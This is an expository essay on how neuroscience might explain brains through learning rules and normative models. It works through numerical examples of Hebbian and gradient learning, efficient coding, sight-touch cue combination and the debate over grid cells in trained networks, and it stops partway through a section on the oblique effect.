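Lillicrap and Kording argue for studying learning instead of final connections, and point out that genes can hold only a limited amount of information. If experience supplies most of the information in an adult brain, people may be able to understand the brain's anatomy and learning rules even if they can't understand its connections.

### How much can genes specify?

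The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four kinds. Picking one of four takes two bits, so the genome holds at most

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits

or 750 megabytes, which is Lillicrap and Kording's upper limit. This counts one copy of the genome, although people inherit two that are nearly identical. It also leaves out the egg cell, whose molecules must already be there to read the DNA.

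The earlier estimate for the synapses of a human brain was 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, nearly 80,000 times as much as the genome holds. The genome therefore can't list the strength of every synapse. It could still specify many synapses through a general rule such as "connect each neuron to its hundred nearest neighbours", which would determine billions of connections. Other connections form by chance, when two growing branches happen to touch. So the gap between the two numbers doesn't measure how much a person has learned.

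It is plausible that experience supplies most of the information in a human brain, but estimates of what people know are also too rough to prove it. The earlier figure of 30 megabytes for knowledge about objects is far less than the genome holds. But it allowed only 1,000 bytes for each kind of object, and Lillicrap and Kording think people may know megabytes about each, which would make at least 30 gigabytes, or 40 times the genome. They add that DNA is hugely redundant and acts through only about 20,000 genes, most of which they think have nothing to do with the brain. If the part of each gene that codes for a protein is about 1,500 base pairs long, those parts hold only 7.5 megabytes in total. But that total leaves out the DNA that controls when and where genes are active, and Lillicrap and Kording admit that nobody knows how much information that DNA carries.

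The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, is large enough to store the worm's wiring. It has about 100 million base pairs, or 200 million bits, which is more than 450 times the roughly 430,000 bits needed for a table with a strength for each of the 302 × 302 pairs of neurons. Genes evidently don't fix all of the worm's connections, because the connections differ between worms. But the size of the genome gives no reason to expect the worm's recipe to be shorter than a description of its wiring.

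### Objective, architecture and learning rule

Lillicrap and Kording take their idea of a recipe from machine learning. The papers that introduced AlexNet and AlphaGo pointed readers to the training data, then described the architecture, the loss function and the training procedure in a few equations. *How learning unfolds in the brain* (Hennig, Oby and colleagues, 2021) applies the same scheme to animals. In this framework, a learning rule improves an objective function within constraints such as the network's architecture.

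Their main examples come from brain-computer interfaces, in which a monkey moves a cursor by changing the activity of about 90 neurons in its motor cortex. The cursor's velocity is

v = Mu

where u lists the neurons' activities and M is a table that the experimenters choose. Suppose there are only two neurons, that activity in neuron 1 pushes the cursor right and activity in neuron 2 pushes it up. With activities of 10 and 5, the cursor moves towards a target on the right at speed 10. If the experimenters swap the two neurons' roles, the speed towards the target drops to 5, and the monkey has to learn to raise the activity of neuron 2.

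The objective here might be to reach the target quickly. The architecture limits which patterns of activity the neurons can produce, and the learning rule turns the result of one attempt into a change in activity on the next. Because the experimenters know M, they can calculate exactly which changes would help. They can rarely do this for natural movements, because nobody fully knows how each neuron affects the muscles.

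Lillicrap and Kording think neuroscientists could use most of their methods to study these components. People who map connections could look for recurring patterns that genes probably specify, instead of recording exactly which neurons connect to each other. Experimenters who stimulate neurons could target the signals that guide learning. Those who record neural responses could ask which objective, architecture and learning rule would have produced them.

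Researchers can test an answer by training an artificial network with the proposed components and comparing the network with the brain. Kunin, Nayebi and colleagues (2020), in *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry*, note that networks trained to classify the ImageNet photographs gave the best quantitative predictions of the activity of neurons along the primate visual pathway. But a good match doesn't confirm each component separately. Hennig and colleagues cite work suggesting that researchers may be unable to identify the brain's objective without also considering its architecture, because the two interact.

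### Three learning rules at one synapse

Suppose an input neuron fires at x = 2 (in arbitrary units), its synapse onto another neuron has strength w = 0.5, and the receiving neuron fires at y = wx = 1. The task requires an output of 0.4, so the synapse is too strong. Let the step size η be 0.1.

A Hebbian rule strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides of it are active:

Δw = ηxy = 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2

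This raises w to 0.7, which makes the output worse, because the rule doesn't depend on the task. Next time, y is 1.4 and w rises by another 0.28, and w will keep growing unless something else limits it. Stanford AI Lab notes that Hebbian learning is rather slow even when researchers fix this problem, because the rule doesn't include the synapse's effects further along in the network.

A gradient rule changes the synapse in whichever direction reduces the loss. If L = ½(y − 0.4)², then

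Δw = −η ∂L/∂w = η(0.4 − y)x = 0.1 × (−0.6) × 2 = −0.12

and w falls to 0.38. This works well, but the synapse needs to receive the error, 0.4 − y. Sometimes a neuron might be able to compute an error by itself. *Embedding stochastic dynamics of the environment in spontaneous activity by prediction-based plasticity* derives an update of the same form for simulated neurons, in which the target is the neuron's own firing rate and the synapses from other neurons learn to predict it.

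A reward-modulated rule needs only a signal of how well things went. The neuron adds a small random variation ξ to its output, and the synapse changes by

Δw = η(R − b)ξx

where R is the reward and b is the usual reward. Let R be −L, so that b is −0.18, the value without any variation. If ξ is 0.2, the output rises to 1.2, R falls to −0.32 and w changes by −0.0056. If ξ is −0.2, R rises to −0.08 and w changes by −0.004. Both changes are in the right direction, but their average, −0.0048, is 25 times smaller than the gradient update.

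With many neurons, the reward becomes much less informative about each one. If 10,000 neurons vary at once and all receive the same reward, most of the change in reward is unrelated to what any one neuron did. Working out which synapses were responsible for a success or an error is called the credit assignment problem.

### Sending errors backward

Backpropagation, the method engineers use to compute gradients in networks with many layers, solves this problem but requires information that a real synapse may not have. Suppose that the receiving neuron passes its activity through a second synapse, of strength v, to produce the final output z = vy. If e is the error in z, the gradient update for the first synapse is

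Δw = ηevx

so the first synapse has to change in proportion to the strength of the second. An artificial network does this by sending errors backward through exact copies of its forward weights. Kunin and colleagues say that no known mechanism in the brain could instantly couple distant synapses in this way, which is known as the weight transport problem.

A method called feedback alignment replaces v in the backward path with a fixed random number. If v is 2 and the random number is 0.5, the update has the right sign but is a quarter of the correct size. If the random number is −0.5, the update initially has the wrong sign. The method can still work because the forward weights gradually become similar to the backward ones, but it fails in deep networks on difficult tasks.

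Another method, weight mirror, trains the backward weights to copy the forward ones. Its inventors reported 69.73 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with an 18-layer network. Kunin and colleagues got 63.5 per cent when they repeated the procedure and 64.07 per cent after trying 824 combinations of settings, and the same settings failed entirely on other architectures. They found out why by analysing a simplified case with one connection. The forward and backward weights grow together without limit if the rule's decay constant is smaller than x², shrink to nothing if it is larger, and are stable only if it equals x².

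Kunin and colleagues therefore added a stabilising term and called the resulting rule information alignment. It is still local, meaning that each change to a synapse depends only on the activity of the two neurons it connects. It transferred to other architectures much better than the rule without the term, but fell further behind backpropagation as networks got deeper. Two non-local rules matched backpropagation, and Kunin and colleagues suggest that a brain might implement them if its neurons could gradually estimate each other's synaptic strengths. So several rules could plausibly train a large network, and we can't tell from good performance which of them a brain uses.

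### Can experimenters identify the rule?

Identifying the brain's learning rule is another inverse problem, with the rule as the unknown. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues tested whether it could be solved under ideal conditions. They trained 1,056 artificial networks, for which they knew the true rule. The networks covered 22 combinations of architecture and task, with four learning rules for each combination and 12 training settings for each rule. Two of the rules, SGDM and Adam, were common versions of backpropagation, and the other two were feedback alignment and information alignment.

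During training, they measured each layer's weights, its activity and how strongly its output responded to changes in its input. These stand for synaptic strengths, firing rates and the effect that stimulating one neuron has on the next. They summarised each measurement with statistics such as the mean and median, then trained classifiers to identify the learning rule from how these statistics changed.

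The best classifier, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), correctly identified each rule more than 99 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A linear classifier was right 42 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the rule. Each example was one layer, so layers from the same network could have appeared in both the training and test data, making the task easier. But when Nayebi and colleagues kept whole architectures out of the training data, the random forest did not do much worse. It also distinguished information alignment from SGDM, although the two reached similar accuracy on ImageNet, so it wasn't just detecting which networks performed better.

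Experimenters record few neurons, and their recordings are noisy. To imitate this, Nayebi and colleagues added random noise and sampled only some of the units in one architecture. They then tested how well the classifier could distinguish feedback alignment from information alignment, where guessing would be right half the time.

| What the experimenter measures | All units, no noise | 0.003% of units, no noise | 0.003% of units, most noise |
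|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic strengths | 89% | 74% | 52% |
| Activity | 86% | 84% | 82% |
| Response of a layer to its input | 95% | 44% | 48% |

Activity was the least informative measurement under perfect conditions, but it was the only one that remained informative with small samples and heavy noise. A few measurements spread widely over training were more useful than the same number close together. Nayebi and colleagues therefore recommend recording several hundred neurons at wide intervals while an animal learns.

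This seems to conflict with an earlier result. Nayebi and colleagues report that Kunin and colleagues could not separate many classes of learning rule using recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects, even with the architecture fixed. But those recordings came from adult monkeys passively looking at pictures, and the responses were averaged over time, whereas the simulated measurements covered the whole of learning. Different rules can presumably lead to similar responses by different routes (another case of degeneracy), so an experimenter who records only from the adult brain misses most of the evidence about which rule was used.

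The classifier could also identify only the four learning rules in its training data, so it would mislabel any other rule a brain used as one of those four. Nayebi and colleagues left out purely Hebbian learning, for example, because it fails to train networks of this kind.

### Rules inferred from animals

Recent experiments have recorded animals during learning, as Nayebi and colleagues recommended, though they address narrower questions. In *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning*, Geadah and Pillow (2025) inferred learning rules from the choices of 31 mice. Each mouse turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or right, and received sugar water for correct answers. The mice trained for a median of 22 days and 12,708 trials.

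Geadah and Pillow modelled each choice as a weighted sum of influences such as the pattern's contrast and the previous choice, and assumed that the weights changed after every trial. In its simplest form the update is

Δw = α(R − β)(1 − p)x

where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the mouse made, β is a baseline for the reward, and the sign of the update favours the chosen side. This is much like the reward-modulated rule for a synapse, and it fitted the data better than a standard alternative in which the animal learns how valuable each choice is.

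Surprisingly, the baseline β was negative. Suppose α is 0.1, p is 0.6, x is 1, and the reward is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a mistake. With a more usual baseline, such as 0.5, a mistake changes the weight by −0.02 and makes the mouse less likely to repeat it. With a baseline of −0.2, the change is +0.008, so the mouse becomes slightly more likely to repeat the mistake. This is consistent with the raw data, in which mice did considerably worse than expected on the trial after an error. The mice also learned one side faster than the other, and their learning rates changed over the course of training.

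These are rules for behaviour, and many different changes in synapses could produce them. *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning* (2025) used imaging to follow individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement. Synapses on the apical dendrites, the branches that extend towards the surface of the brain, tended to strengthen when nearby synapses were active at the same time. Synapses on the basal dendrites, around the cell body, followed a different rule. Takaki Komiyama, the study's senior author, concludes in UC San Diego's *groundbreaking study uncovers how our brain learns* that a single neuron performs distinct computations in parallel in different compartments. A theory with one learning rule for the whole brain, or even for a whole neuron, would therefore be too simple.

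Experimenters also need to know where learning takes place. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, Daie, Aitken and colleagues (2026) gave mice control of a reward port through the activity of one neuron in the motor cortex. Within 40 trials, that neuron's average response had more than doubled. This could have resulted from changes to connections within the motor cortex or in the areas that send it signals. Simulated networks could learn the task equally quickly either way.

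In the simulations where local connections changed, pairs of neurons whose activity became more correlated also came to influence each other more strongly under stimulation. This relationship was absent when only the incoming connections changed. Daie and colleagues therefore looked for it in mice by stimulating groups of ten neurons with light at the end of consecutive days. They found it across about 82,000 pairings of a stimulated group with another neuron, which is evidence that local connections changed. But the correlation was only 0.06, so changes in correlated activity explained less than half a per cent of the variation in measured connectivity. Noisy measurements may account for much of the rest. The experiment shows where some of the learning happened, but not which learning rule produced it.

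### Is knowing the recipe enough?

Ierusalem and Senin (2019), in *What does it mean to understand?*, reply to Lillicrap and Kording that understanding a network's code isn't the same as understanding the network, just as describing a brain by the laws of physics wouldn't be the same as understanding the brain. They imagine a network with 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code. People would still understand the code better than the weights, because they can trace how each line affects the others. But when engineers choose a bad architecture, they can't always say what it will do or why it was a mistake. Ierusalem and Senin would accept that someone understood neural networks if that person could predict that 101 layers would work better than 100.

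Their example is a fair criticism of the emphasis on short descriptions. Kunin and colleagues' experience with weight mirror also supports this criticism, since they had the complete recipe and still had to try 824 combinations of settings. But they then explained the failure mathematically and designed a more stable rule, so people can understand recipes more deeply than by just reading the code.

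Lillicrap and Kording claim that the recipe helps people predict and change a network, but they don't claim that it shows how the trained network works. The recipe leaves much unexplained. Two people with the same genes and learning rules would know different things if they had lived different lives, and explaining the difference would require describing their experiences, which may be as hard as describing their synapses.

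Learning rules can explain very little about innate behaviour, such as how a foal stands within hours of birth. Lillicrap and Kording can reply that innate circuits are part of the architecture, and they recommend studying development as well as learning. Hennig and colleagues similarly say that brains have built-in assumptions that make some tasks easy to learn and others surprisingly hard. Lillicrap and Kording's reply is reasonable, but it means the task is now to explain how genes build a circuit rather than to find a learning rule. The size of the worm's genome suggests that, for the worm, this explanation might be longer than a description of the circuit itself.

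### Changes that do not improve performance

Hennig and colleagues favour explaining learning as optimisation, but they describe three features of neural activity that are hard to explain this way. The first is that neurons vary together in patterns that learning often doesn't change. Within a single day, monkeys learned new cursor mappings more easily when the mappings used their neurons' existing patterns of shared activity. Training an artificial network can usually adjust every weight, so we would expect it to remove a pattern that limited performance.

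A reward-modulated rule could help to explain how such patterns affect learning. If a brain tries random variations in activity and favours those that work, the average change in activity is proportional to

Σg

where g lists how much performance would improve with each neuron's activity and Σ is the table of how the neurons vary together. Suppose that only neuron 1 affects the cursor, so g = (1, 0), and that both neurons have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. The change is then proportional to (1, 0.8). Neuron 2 changes almost as much as neuron 1, although it has no effect on the cursor. The brain would still be improving its performance, but by an indirect route.

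The brain also seems to use several learning processes at once, even for a simple task. When people learn to reach for an object, some processes respond to the visible error in the hand's movement and others only to whether the reach succeeded. In monkeys using a brain-computer interface, changes within hours reduced errors in the cursor's direction, while changes over weeks raised the rate of reward. After weeks of practice, monkeys could also produce new patterns of neural activity. Hennig and colleagues suggest that fast learning mostly changes the signals that reach the motor cortex and slow learning changes its connections. However, Daie and colleagues' results indicate that local connections can also change quickly.

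Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, had already proposed that the brain has many objective functions, which differ between areas and over development. This allows for several processes, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher who can add a new objective whenever the data don't fit can explain any change. Each objective needs separate evidence, such as a process that stops when the experimenter removes one kind of feedback.

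Much of the change in neural activity during learning has nothing to do with the task, and this is the hardest feature to accommodate. Activity drifts even when an animal performs a familiar task, and it shifts with arousal, thirst and fatigue. In one of Hennig and colleagues' experiments, these shifts may have made up most of the change in activity, and they affected the cursor's speed and direction. Suppose learning would change the activity of two neurons by (2, 0) and a fall in arousal changes it by (−3, 1). The experimenter observes the sum, (−1, 1). If performance improves with neuron 1's activity, performance gets worse, and the experimenter might wrongly reject the correct objective.

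Hennig and colleagues suggest that some of these changes could help to preserve older memories, or move the brain out of a mediocre solution that it could never escape through small improvements. Useful or not, these changes make learning rules harder to identify. An artificial network trained by gradient descent changes only in response to its task, so Nayebi and colleagues' classifier never had to separate learning from drift or arousal. It might do much worse on a real brain. Hennig and colleagues propose tracking an animal's pupil size and fidgeting, which vary with its internal state, to estimate how much of the change in neural activity comes from that state and how much from learning.

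## Explaining brains as good solutions to a problem

If learning or evolution has brought a neural circuit close to the best solution to a problem, a researcher who knows the problem might predict how the circuit behaves without knowing its synapses or its learning rule.

A normative model requires four choices:

- the task
- the statistics of the environment, meaning how often the animal meets each situation
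- the constraints, such as noise or limited energy
- the objective function

Researchers can then find the best solution mathematically. Suppose a cell in a fly's eye can respond to each of 100 levels of contrast with one of ten voltages. There are 10^100 possible response curves, and a normative model picks one. To test the model, an experimenter only has to measure how often each contrast occurs around flies and how the cell responds. However, many different circuits could produce the same curve, so the model constrains the cell's responses much more than the mechanism that produces them.

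### A response curve with no free parameters

In the 1950s, Attneave and Barlow suggested that sensory neurons represent their input as efficiently as possible, an idea now known as efficient coding. Bialek (2002), in *Thinking about the brain*, works out what this means for a single cell whose response r depends on a stimulus s:

r = g(s) + noise

Assume that r has to stay between 0 and 1, and that the noise is small and equally strong at every level of response. The information that r carries about s is

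I = H(r) − H(noise)

where H again measures how varied a quantity is. No choice of g changes the noise, so the best g is the one that makes the responses as varied as possible. A cell with four distinguishable levels of response can supply up to 2 bits if it uses all four equally often. If it spends 70 per cent of its time at one level and 10 per cent at each of the others, it can supply at most 1.36.

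To use its whole range equally often, the cell has to be most sensitive to the stimuli it meets most often. If p(s) is the probability density of s, then

dg/ds = p(s), and so g(s) = ∫ p(s′) ds′

with the integral running from the lowest stimulus up to s. This is the cumulative distribution of the stimuli. If 30 per cent of the contrasts in nature lie below some value, the cell's response to that value should be 30 per cent of the way up its range.

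Suppose contrasts run from 0 to 100 and 70 per cent of them fall between 40 and 60. A cell whose response rises linearly with contrast would use only a fifth of its response range on these contrasts. The best cell uses 70 per cent, which makes it on average 3.5 times as sensitive as the linear cell to differences among them, but less than half as sensitive to differences among the rest.

Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, tested this prediction on cells that receive signals directly from the light receptors in a fly's eye. Laughlin scanned woodland and lakeside scenes with a detector that imitated the fly's optics to find how often each contrast occurred, then measured how six cells responded when a light suddenly became brighter or dimmer. The response curve was close to the cumulative distribution of the contrasts. Bialek points out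 that the prediction had no free parameters to adjust for a better match.

But the match wasn't perfect, and *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes* (Schaffner, Bao and colleagues, 2023) got a closer one with a different objective. Laughlin's curve also minimises the number of mistakes a fly makes in telling two contrasts apart. Schaffner and colleagues instead minimised the reward the fly loses through its mistakes, assuming that it loses more by confusing two very different contrasts than two similar ones. The slope of the best curve is then proportional to p(s)^(2/3). If one contrast is eight times as common as another, the cell should be four times as sensitive to it, rather than eight times as in Laughlin's curve. This curve has no free parameters either, but it assumes that reward rises in proportion to contrast. Nobody knows whether that is true for blowflies, and Schaffner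 and colleagues call the result anecdotal.

A more demanding test is to change one of the four ingredients and see whether the brain changes as predicted. Schaffner and colleagues changed the objective for 86 people who had to judge which of two striped patches was closer to diagonal. In one condition, people earned a fixed sum for every correct answer. In the other, they earned between 1 and 46 Swiss francs depending on how diagonal the chosen patch was. Nearly diagonal patches were equally rare in both conditions, but people in the second became relatively better at judging them, as the theory predicts.

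Changing the statistics of the environment has given a less clear result. In natural scenes, neighbouring points tend to be similarly bright, so a cell can avoid sending repeated information by subtracting the brightness of the surroundings. In *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) compared how 172 cells from marmoset retinas responded to films of natural scenes and to random flicker, which has no such regularity. In all four groups of cells, the surroundings had a stronger opposing effect during the films, as efficient coding would suggest. But the stronger effect removed significantly more repetition in only one group, and cells in that group removed it even with the filters estimated from flicker. Vystrčilová and colleagues conclude that efficient coding explains only part of the adaptation.

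### Combining sight and touch

Suppose that someone looks at a small ridge while feeling it between finger and thumb, and has to judge its height. Sight gives an estimate x₁ and touch gives an estimate x₂. Both are right on average, but they have independent errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. If the person gives sight a weight of w and touch the remaining 1 − w, the combined estimate is

x = wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂

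and its variance is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

This is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero, which gives

w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Each sense's weight should therefore be proportional to the inverse of its variance. If σ₁ is 1 millimetre and σ₂ is 2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The variance is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, so the combined standard deviation is 0.89 millimetres, which is better than either sense alone. Equal weights would give 1.12, which is worse than ignoring touch. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, gives the same weights if the errors follow a bell curve and the person has no prior expectation about the height.

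Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, tested this rule with a virtual ridge. They first measured how precisely people could judge its height by sight alone, with different amounts of visual noise, and by touch alone. From these measurements they calculated how much weight people should give each sense when using both. They then made the ridge look slightly taller or shorter than it felt. For example, if the ridge looks 50 millimetres high and feels 55, someone who gives sight a weight of 0.8 and touch a weight of 0.2 should judge it to be 51 millimetres high. People's judgements were close to the predictions. They relied mostly on sight when the image was clear and mostly on touch when it was very noisy.

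They also measured how precise people were with both senses together. Precision matters because someone could get the same average of 51 by relying on sight 80 per cent of the time and on touch the other 20 per cent. Even if the two senses agreed on average, switching like this would give a variance of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, and a standard deviation of 1.26 instead of 0.89. People were about as precise as the best rule allows, so they were probably combining the senses rather than switching between them. The experiment doesn't show how neurons do this.

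### Networks as approximate solutions

For tasks such as recognising a balloon, researchers can't derive the best solution with a few lines of algebra. They can use trained networks instead, as they do when they test ideas about learning. They still make the same four choices, but use gradient descent to find the solution. The trained network is a looser kind of normative model because gradient descent doesn't always find the best solution, and the one it finds can depend on details such as the random starting weights.

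The approach has worked surprisingly well. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* lists similarities between trained networks and neurons in brain areas that deal with vision, hearing, planning and navigation. Researchers have also used such networks to design stimuli that excite chosen neurons as strongly as possible. This is better evidence than a good fit to existing recordings, because the network's predictions about new stimuli could easily have been wrong.

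Measures of fit can also be misleading. Researchers often predict each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the activities of a network's units. A network whose units show many different patterns gives this procedure more patterns to combine, so it might score well even if it works differently from the brain. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, found signs of this in models of the mouse entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation. The networks with more varied activity had higher published scores. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary, but two other groups soon found the same relationship in macaque vision and human hearing.

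### Choosing the objective afterwards

Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, accused modellers of adjusting their assumptions until the mind looked optimal. Suppose people in the ridge experiment had given touch a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.2. A modeller could say that touch becomes more reliable when people can also see the object. If the standard deviation of touch estimates fell from 2 millimetres to 1.36, a weight of 0.35 would be optimal. The modeller could also change the prior expectation or the penalties for different errors. Bowers and Davis added that modellers rarely check whether a simpler, non-Bayesian rule would explain the data equally well.

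Griffiths, Chater, Norris and Pouget replied in the same year that Bayesian modelling is a framework for stating theories, and that its users rarely claim that behaviour is optimal. Bowers and Davis answered that many do appear to claim this. If they don't, we learn much less from the framework about how the mind works than most readers suppose.

The accusation is fair for only some models. Ernst and Banks couldn't have adjusted σ₁ and σ₂ to suit their result, because they had measured them in separate trials. Laughlin had also measured the contrasts. The reward-based account of the fly's eye is more vulnerable to it, since it depends on a link between contrast and reward that nobody has measured.

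Comparing the cells with a rival model also helps. In The Transmitter's *Must a theory be falsifiable to contribute to good science?*, the neuroscientist Stephanie Palmer describes finding that groups of retinal cells carried about as much information about the future of a stimulus as is mathematically possible. Reviewers were hostile, and Palmer realised that any cell that behaved as textbooks describe might do the same. Palmer then tested the standard model of these cells on the same stimuli, and it fell short of the limit, which made the original finding much more convincing.

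A general principle such as "the brain is Bayesian" can't be refuted on its own, because it predicts nothing about, say, how far someone will move an arm until a researcher adds a specific model. In the same discussion, Cian O'Donnell calls such principles "distal" for this reason, and David Barack would rather call them frameworks than theories. Both think they are useful. Barack argues that the optimum gives researchers a standard to measure the brain against, and that the brain's departures from it are also informative. In the marmoset retina, for example, efficient coding didn't explain the changes in three of the four groups of cells, which gives researchers a reason to look for other pressures on those cells.

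### Does evolution reach the optimum?

Barack also points out that brains are often suboptimal and that nobody knows exactly which environments shaped them. Palmer answers that the best normative models concern abilities under strong selection, such as a fly's ability to see an approaching threat.

Researchers can sometimes measure how close a brain comes to the optimum. Bialek describes experiments in which people in the dark could reliably see flashes that delivered only five to seven photons to the retina. The photons landed on different receptor cells, so each cell must have responded to a single photon. People can't do much better because the light-sensitive molecules occasionally change shape by themselves, which a cell can't distinguish from the arrival of a photon. Each molecule does this only about once in 1,000 years, but a receptor cell has about a billion of them, and the brain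 has to pick out the flash from the false signals of hundreds of receptor cells.

Other systems are further from their limits. H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly, uses about half of its theoretical capacity to carry information. Bialek reports that firing rates differed by up to a factor of three between flies watching the same film, while this efficiency stayed within 10 per cent. So a quantity from a normative theory can vary less across animals than the details of their neurons' activity, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain brains without measuring every part.

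Bialek also acknowledges that researchers collecting such cases risk ending up with a list of unrelated tasks that brains do well, and no principle to predict which tasks belong on it.

Barack suggests treating the optimum as a starting point. The modeller compares it with the animal's behaviour, adds a realistic constraint where they differ, and repeats. This is sensible, but a modeller who keeps adding constraints can eventually make any behaviour look optimal. To avoid this, researchers have to measure the constraints separately. Statistical tests of optimality, covered in a later section, can also help.

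### More than one best solution

Even if a brain has reached an optimum, it may be hard to tell what it is optimal for. When errors are bell-shaped, the weights in the ridge experiment both minimise the average squared error and maximise the chance of being within a millimetre of the truth. Measuring the weights could not show which of these the brain is optimised for. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this problem and its reverse, in which one objective has several solutions and the brain reaches a different one from the artificial network.

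*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* argues that a few biological constraints can remove much of this freedom. Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent variables, a and b, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. One neuron could represent a and the other b, or they could represent the mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Both codes carry the same information.

But firing rates can't be negative. Each neuron therefore needs a baseline, which is 1 for the separate code and √2 for the mixed one. If the energy cost is the average of the squared firing rate, then each neuron costs

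separate code: 1/3 + 1² = 1.33

mixed code: 1/3 + (√2)² = 2.33

where 1/3 is the variance of the signal. The separate code is much cheaper, so the model now predicts what each neuron should respond to. The paper admits that its general thesis is still far from substantiated. In vision, researchers often don't even know what the task is.

### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells have been a hard case for normative models. These neurons in the entorhinal cortex each fire whenever the animal reaches a point in a triangular lattice across the floor. They are grouped into modules, and cells in the same module have the same spacing between lattice points. The spacing typically grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next.

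Many researchers connect grid cells with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up velocity over time. Several groups trained networks to do this and found units that fired in lattices like those of grid cells. This looked like an excellent normative explanation, since the lattice seemed to emerge from the task alone.

Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks to find out how often learning to track position produces grid cells. Each network received a starting position and then a series of velocities in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, and had to output its position. Most learned to do this to within 10 centimetres, but few developed anything like grid cells, even though a network passed if just one unit scored above a threshold and the search concentrated on settings that had produced grids before.

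Whether grid cells developed depended on how the network had to report its position. Networks that gave coordinates didn't develop them, and neither did networks whose output units each had a simple bump of activity around one place. Lattices appeared only when a ring of suppression surrounded each bump, and only for particular widths and strengths. The output units were supposed to represent place cells, but real place cells have no such ring. Their firing fields also vary in width, and many of the cells fire in several places. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the output units this variety, the networks tracked position just as accurately but no longer developed grid cells.

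An older theory of pattern formation helps to explain why the ring matters. Imagine a line of neurons, arranged by the positions they represent, that excite their neighbours with strength α_E over a width σ_E and inhibit others with strength α_I over a greater width σ_I. If the inhibition is strong enough, the pattern that grows fastest has a spatial frequency k given by

k² = 2 ln(α_I σ_I³ / α_E σ_E³) / (σ_I² − σ_E²)

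and its bumps are 2π/k apart. With widths of 10 and 20 centimetres and inhibition half as strong as excitation, the bumps are about 65 centimetres apart. Doubling both widths doubles the spacing. Without any inhibition, the fastest-growing pattern is uniform activity with no bumps at all.

In a trained network, the ring around each output bump plays a similar role to the inhibition, so a programmer who sets the width of the bumps also sets the spacing of the grid. Schaeffer and colleagues found this, and also found that almost every network had only one module.

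Sorscher, Mel and colleagues had already used pattern formation to explain the trained networks in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019). In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), they replied to the criticism. They argued that grid cells emerge when this theory predicts they will and not otherwise, so thousands of failures under the wrong conditions don't make the result fragile. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), they added that their trained networks fitted real neural responses significantly better than hand-designed models did.

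This is a reasonable response to the charge of fragility, but not to the charge that modellers had built the result into the networks. A theory may correctly identify which outputs lead to grids without giving reason to think that a brain has those outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that most networks failed to form lattices even when the theory allowed them. In one search of 1,086 networks, just one did better than the usual recipe, and two others that differed from it only in their random seeds did badly.

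Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues concluded in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. Their *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) repeated that networks almost never learn grid-like tuning from path integration unless researchers insert it separately.

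Grid cells may still have a normative explanation, but path integration alone seems too weak a requirement to provide one. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed adding others, including non-negative activity, error correction and the capacity to represent very many positions. Capacity could explain why grid cells form several modules with different spacings. A module with a spacing of 30 centimetres can't distinguish places 30 centimetres apart, but its combined pattern with a 40-centimetre module repeats only every 120 centimetres. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and others trained networks on such objectives, without specifying any output bumps, and obtained multiple modules.

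The people who chose these new objectives already knew what grid cells look like, so the models need to predict something nobody has yet observed. Earlier models of grid cells with hand-designed connections predicted that two grid cells would keep the same relationship to each other in every environment and behavioural state, and experiments later confirmed it. Schaeffer and colleagues want researchers to hold trained networks to the same standard.

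## Testing the strategies against one another and combining them

People can detect smaller changes of tilt in nearly vertical or horizontal lines than in nearly diagonal ones, which psychologists call the oblique effect. Vertical and horizontal edges are also the most common in natural scenes. Efficient coding explains this match between sensitivity and frequency as the best use of limited capacity.

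In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) offer another explanation. A system that learns in small steps becomes sensitive to common features first. If learning stops before the rare features catch up, the result looks like an efficient code, even if the system's capacity was never a constraint.

### The oblique effect in artificial networks

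Benjamin and colleagues examined three networks trained to classify the ImageNet photographs: VGG16 and ResNet18, which are convolutional, and a vision transformer. The networks had no internal noise when tested, and their inner layers had more units than the images had pixels, so a shortage of capacity was an unlikely cause of anything they did. Benjamin and colleagues presented striped patches at different angles θ and calculated each layer's sensitivity,

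D(θ) = Σ (∂yᵢ/∂θ)²

where yᵢ is the activity of unit i. If turning the stripes by one degree changes one unit's activity by 3 and another's by 4, D is 9 + 16 = 25.

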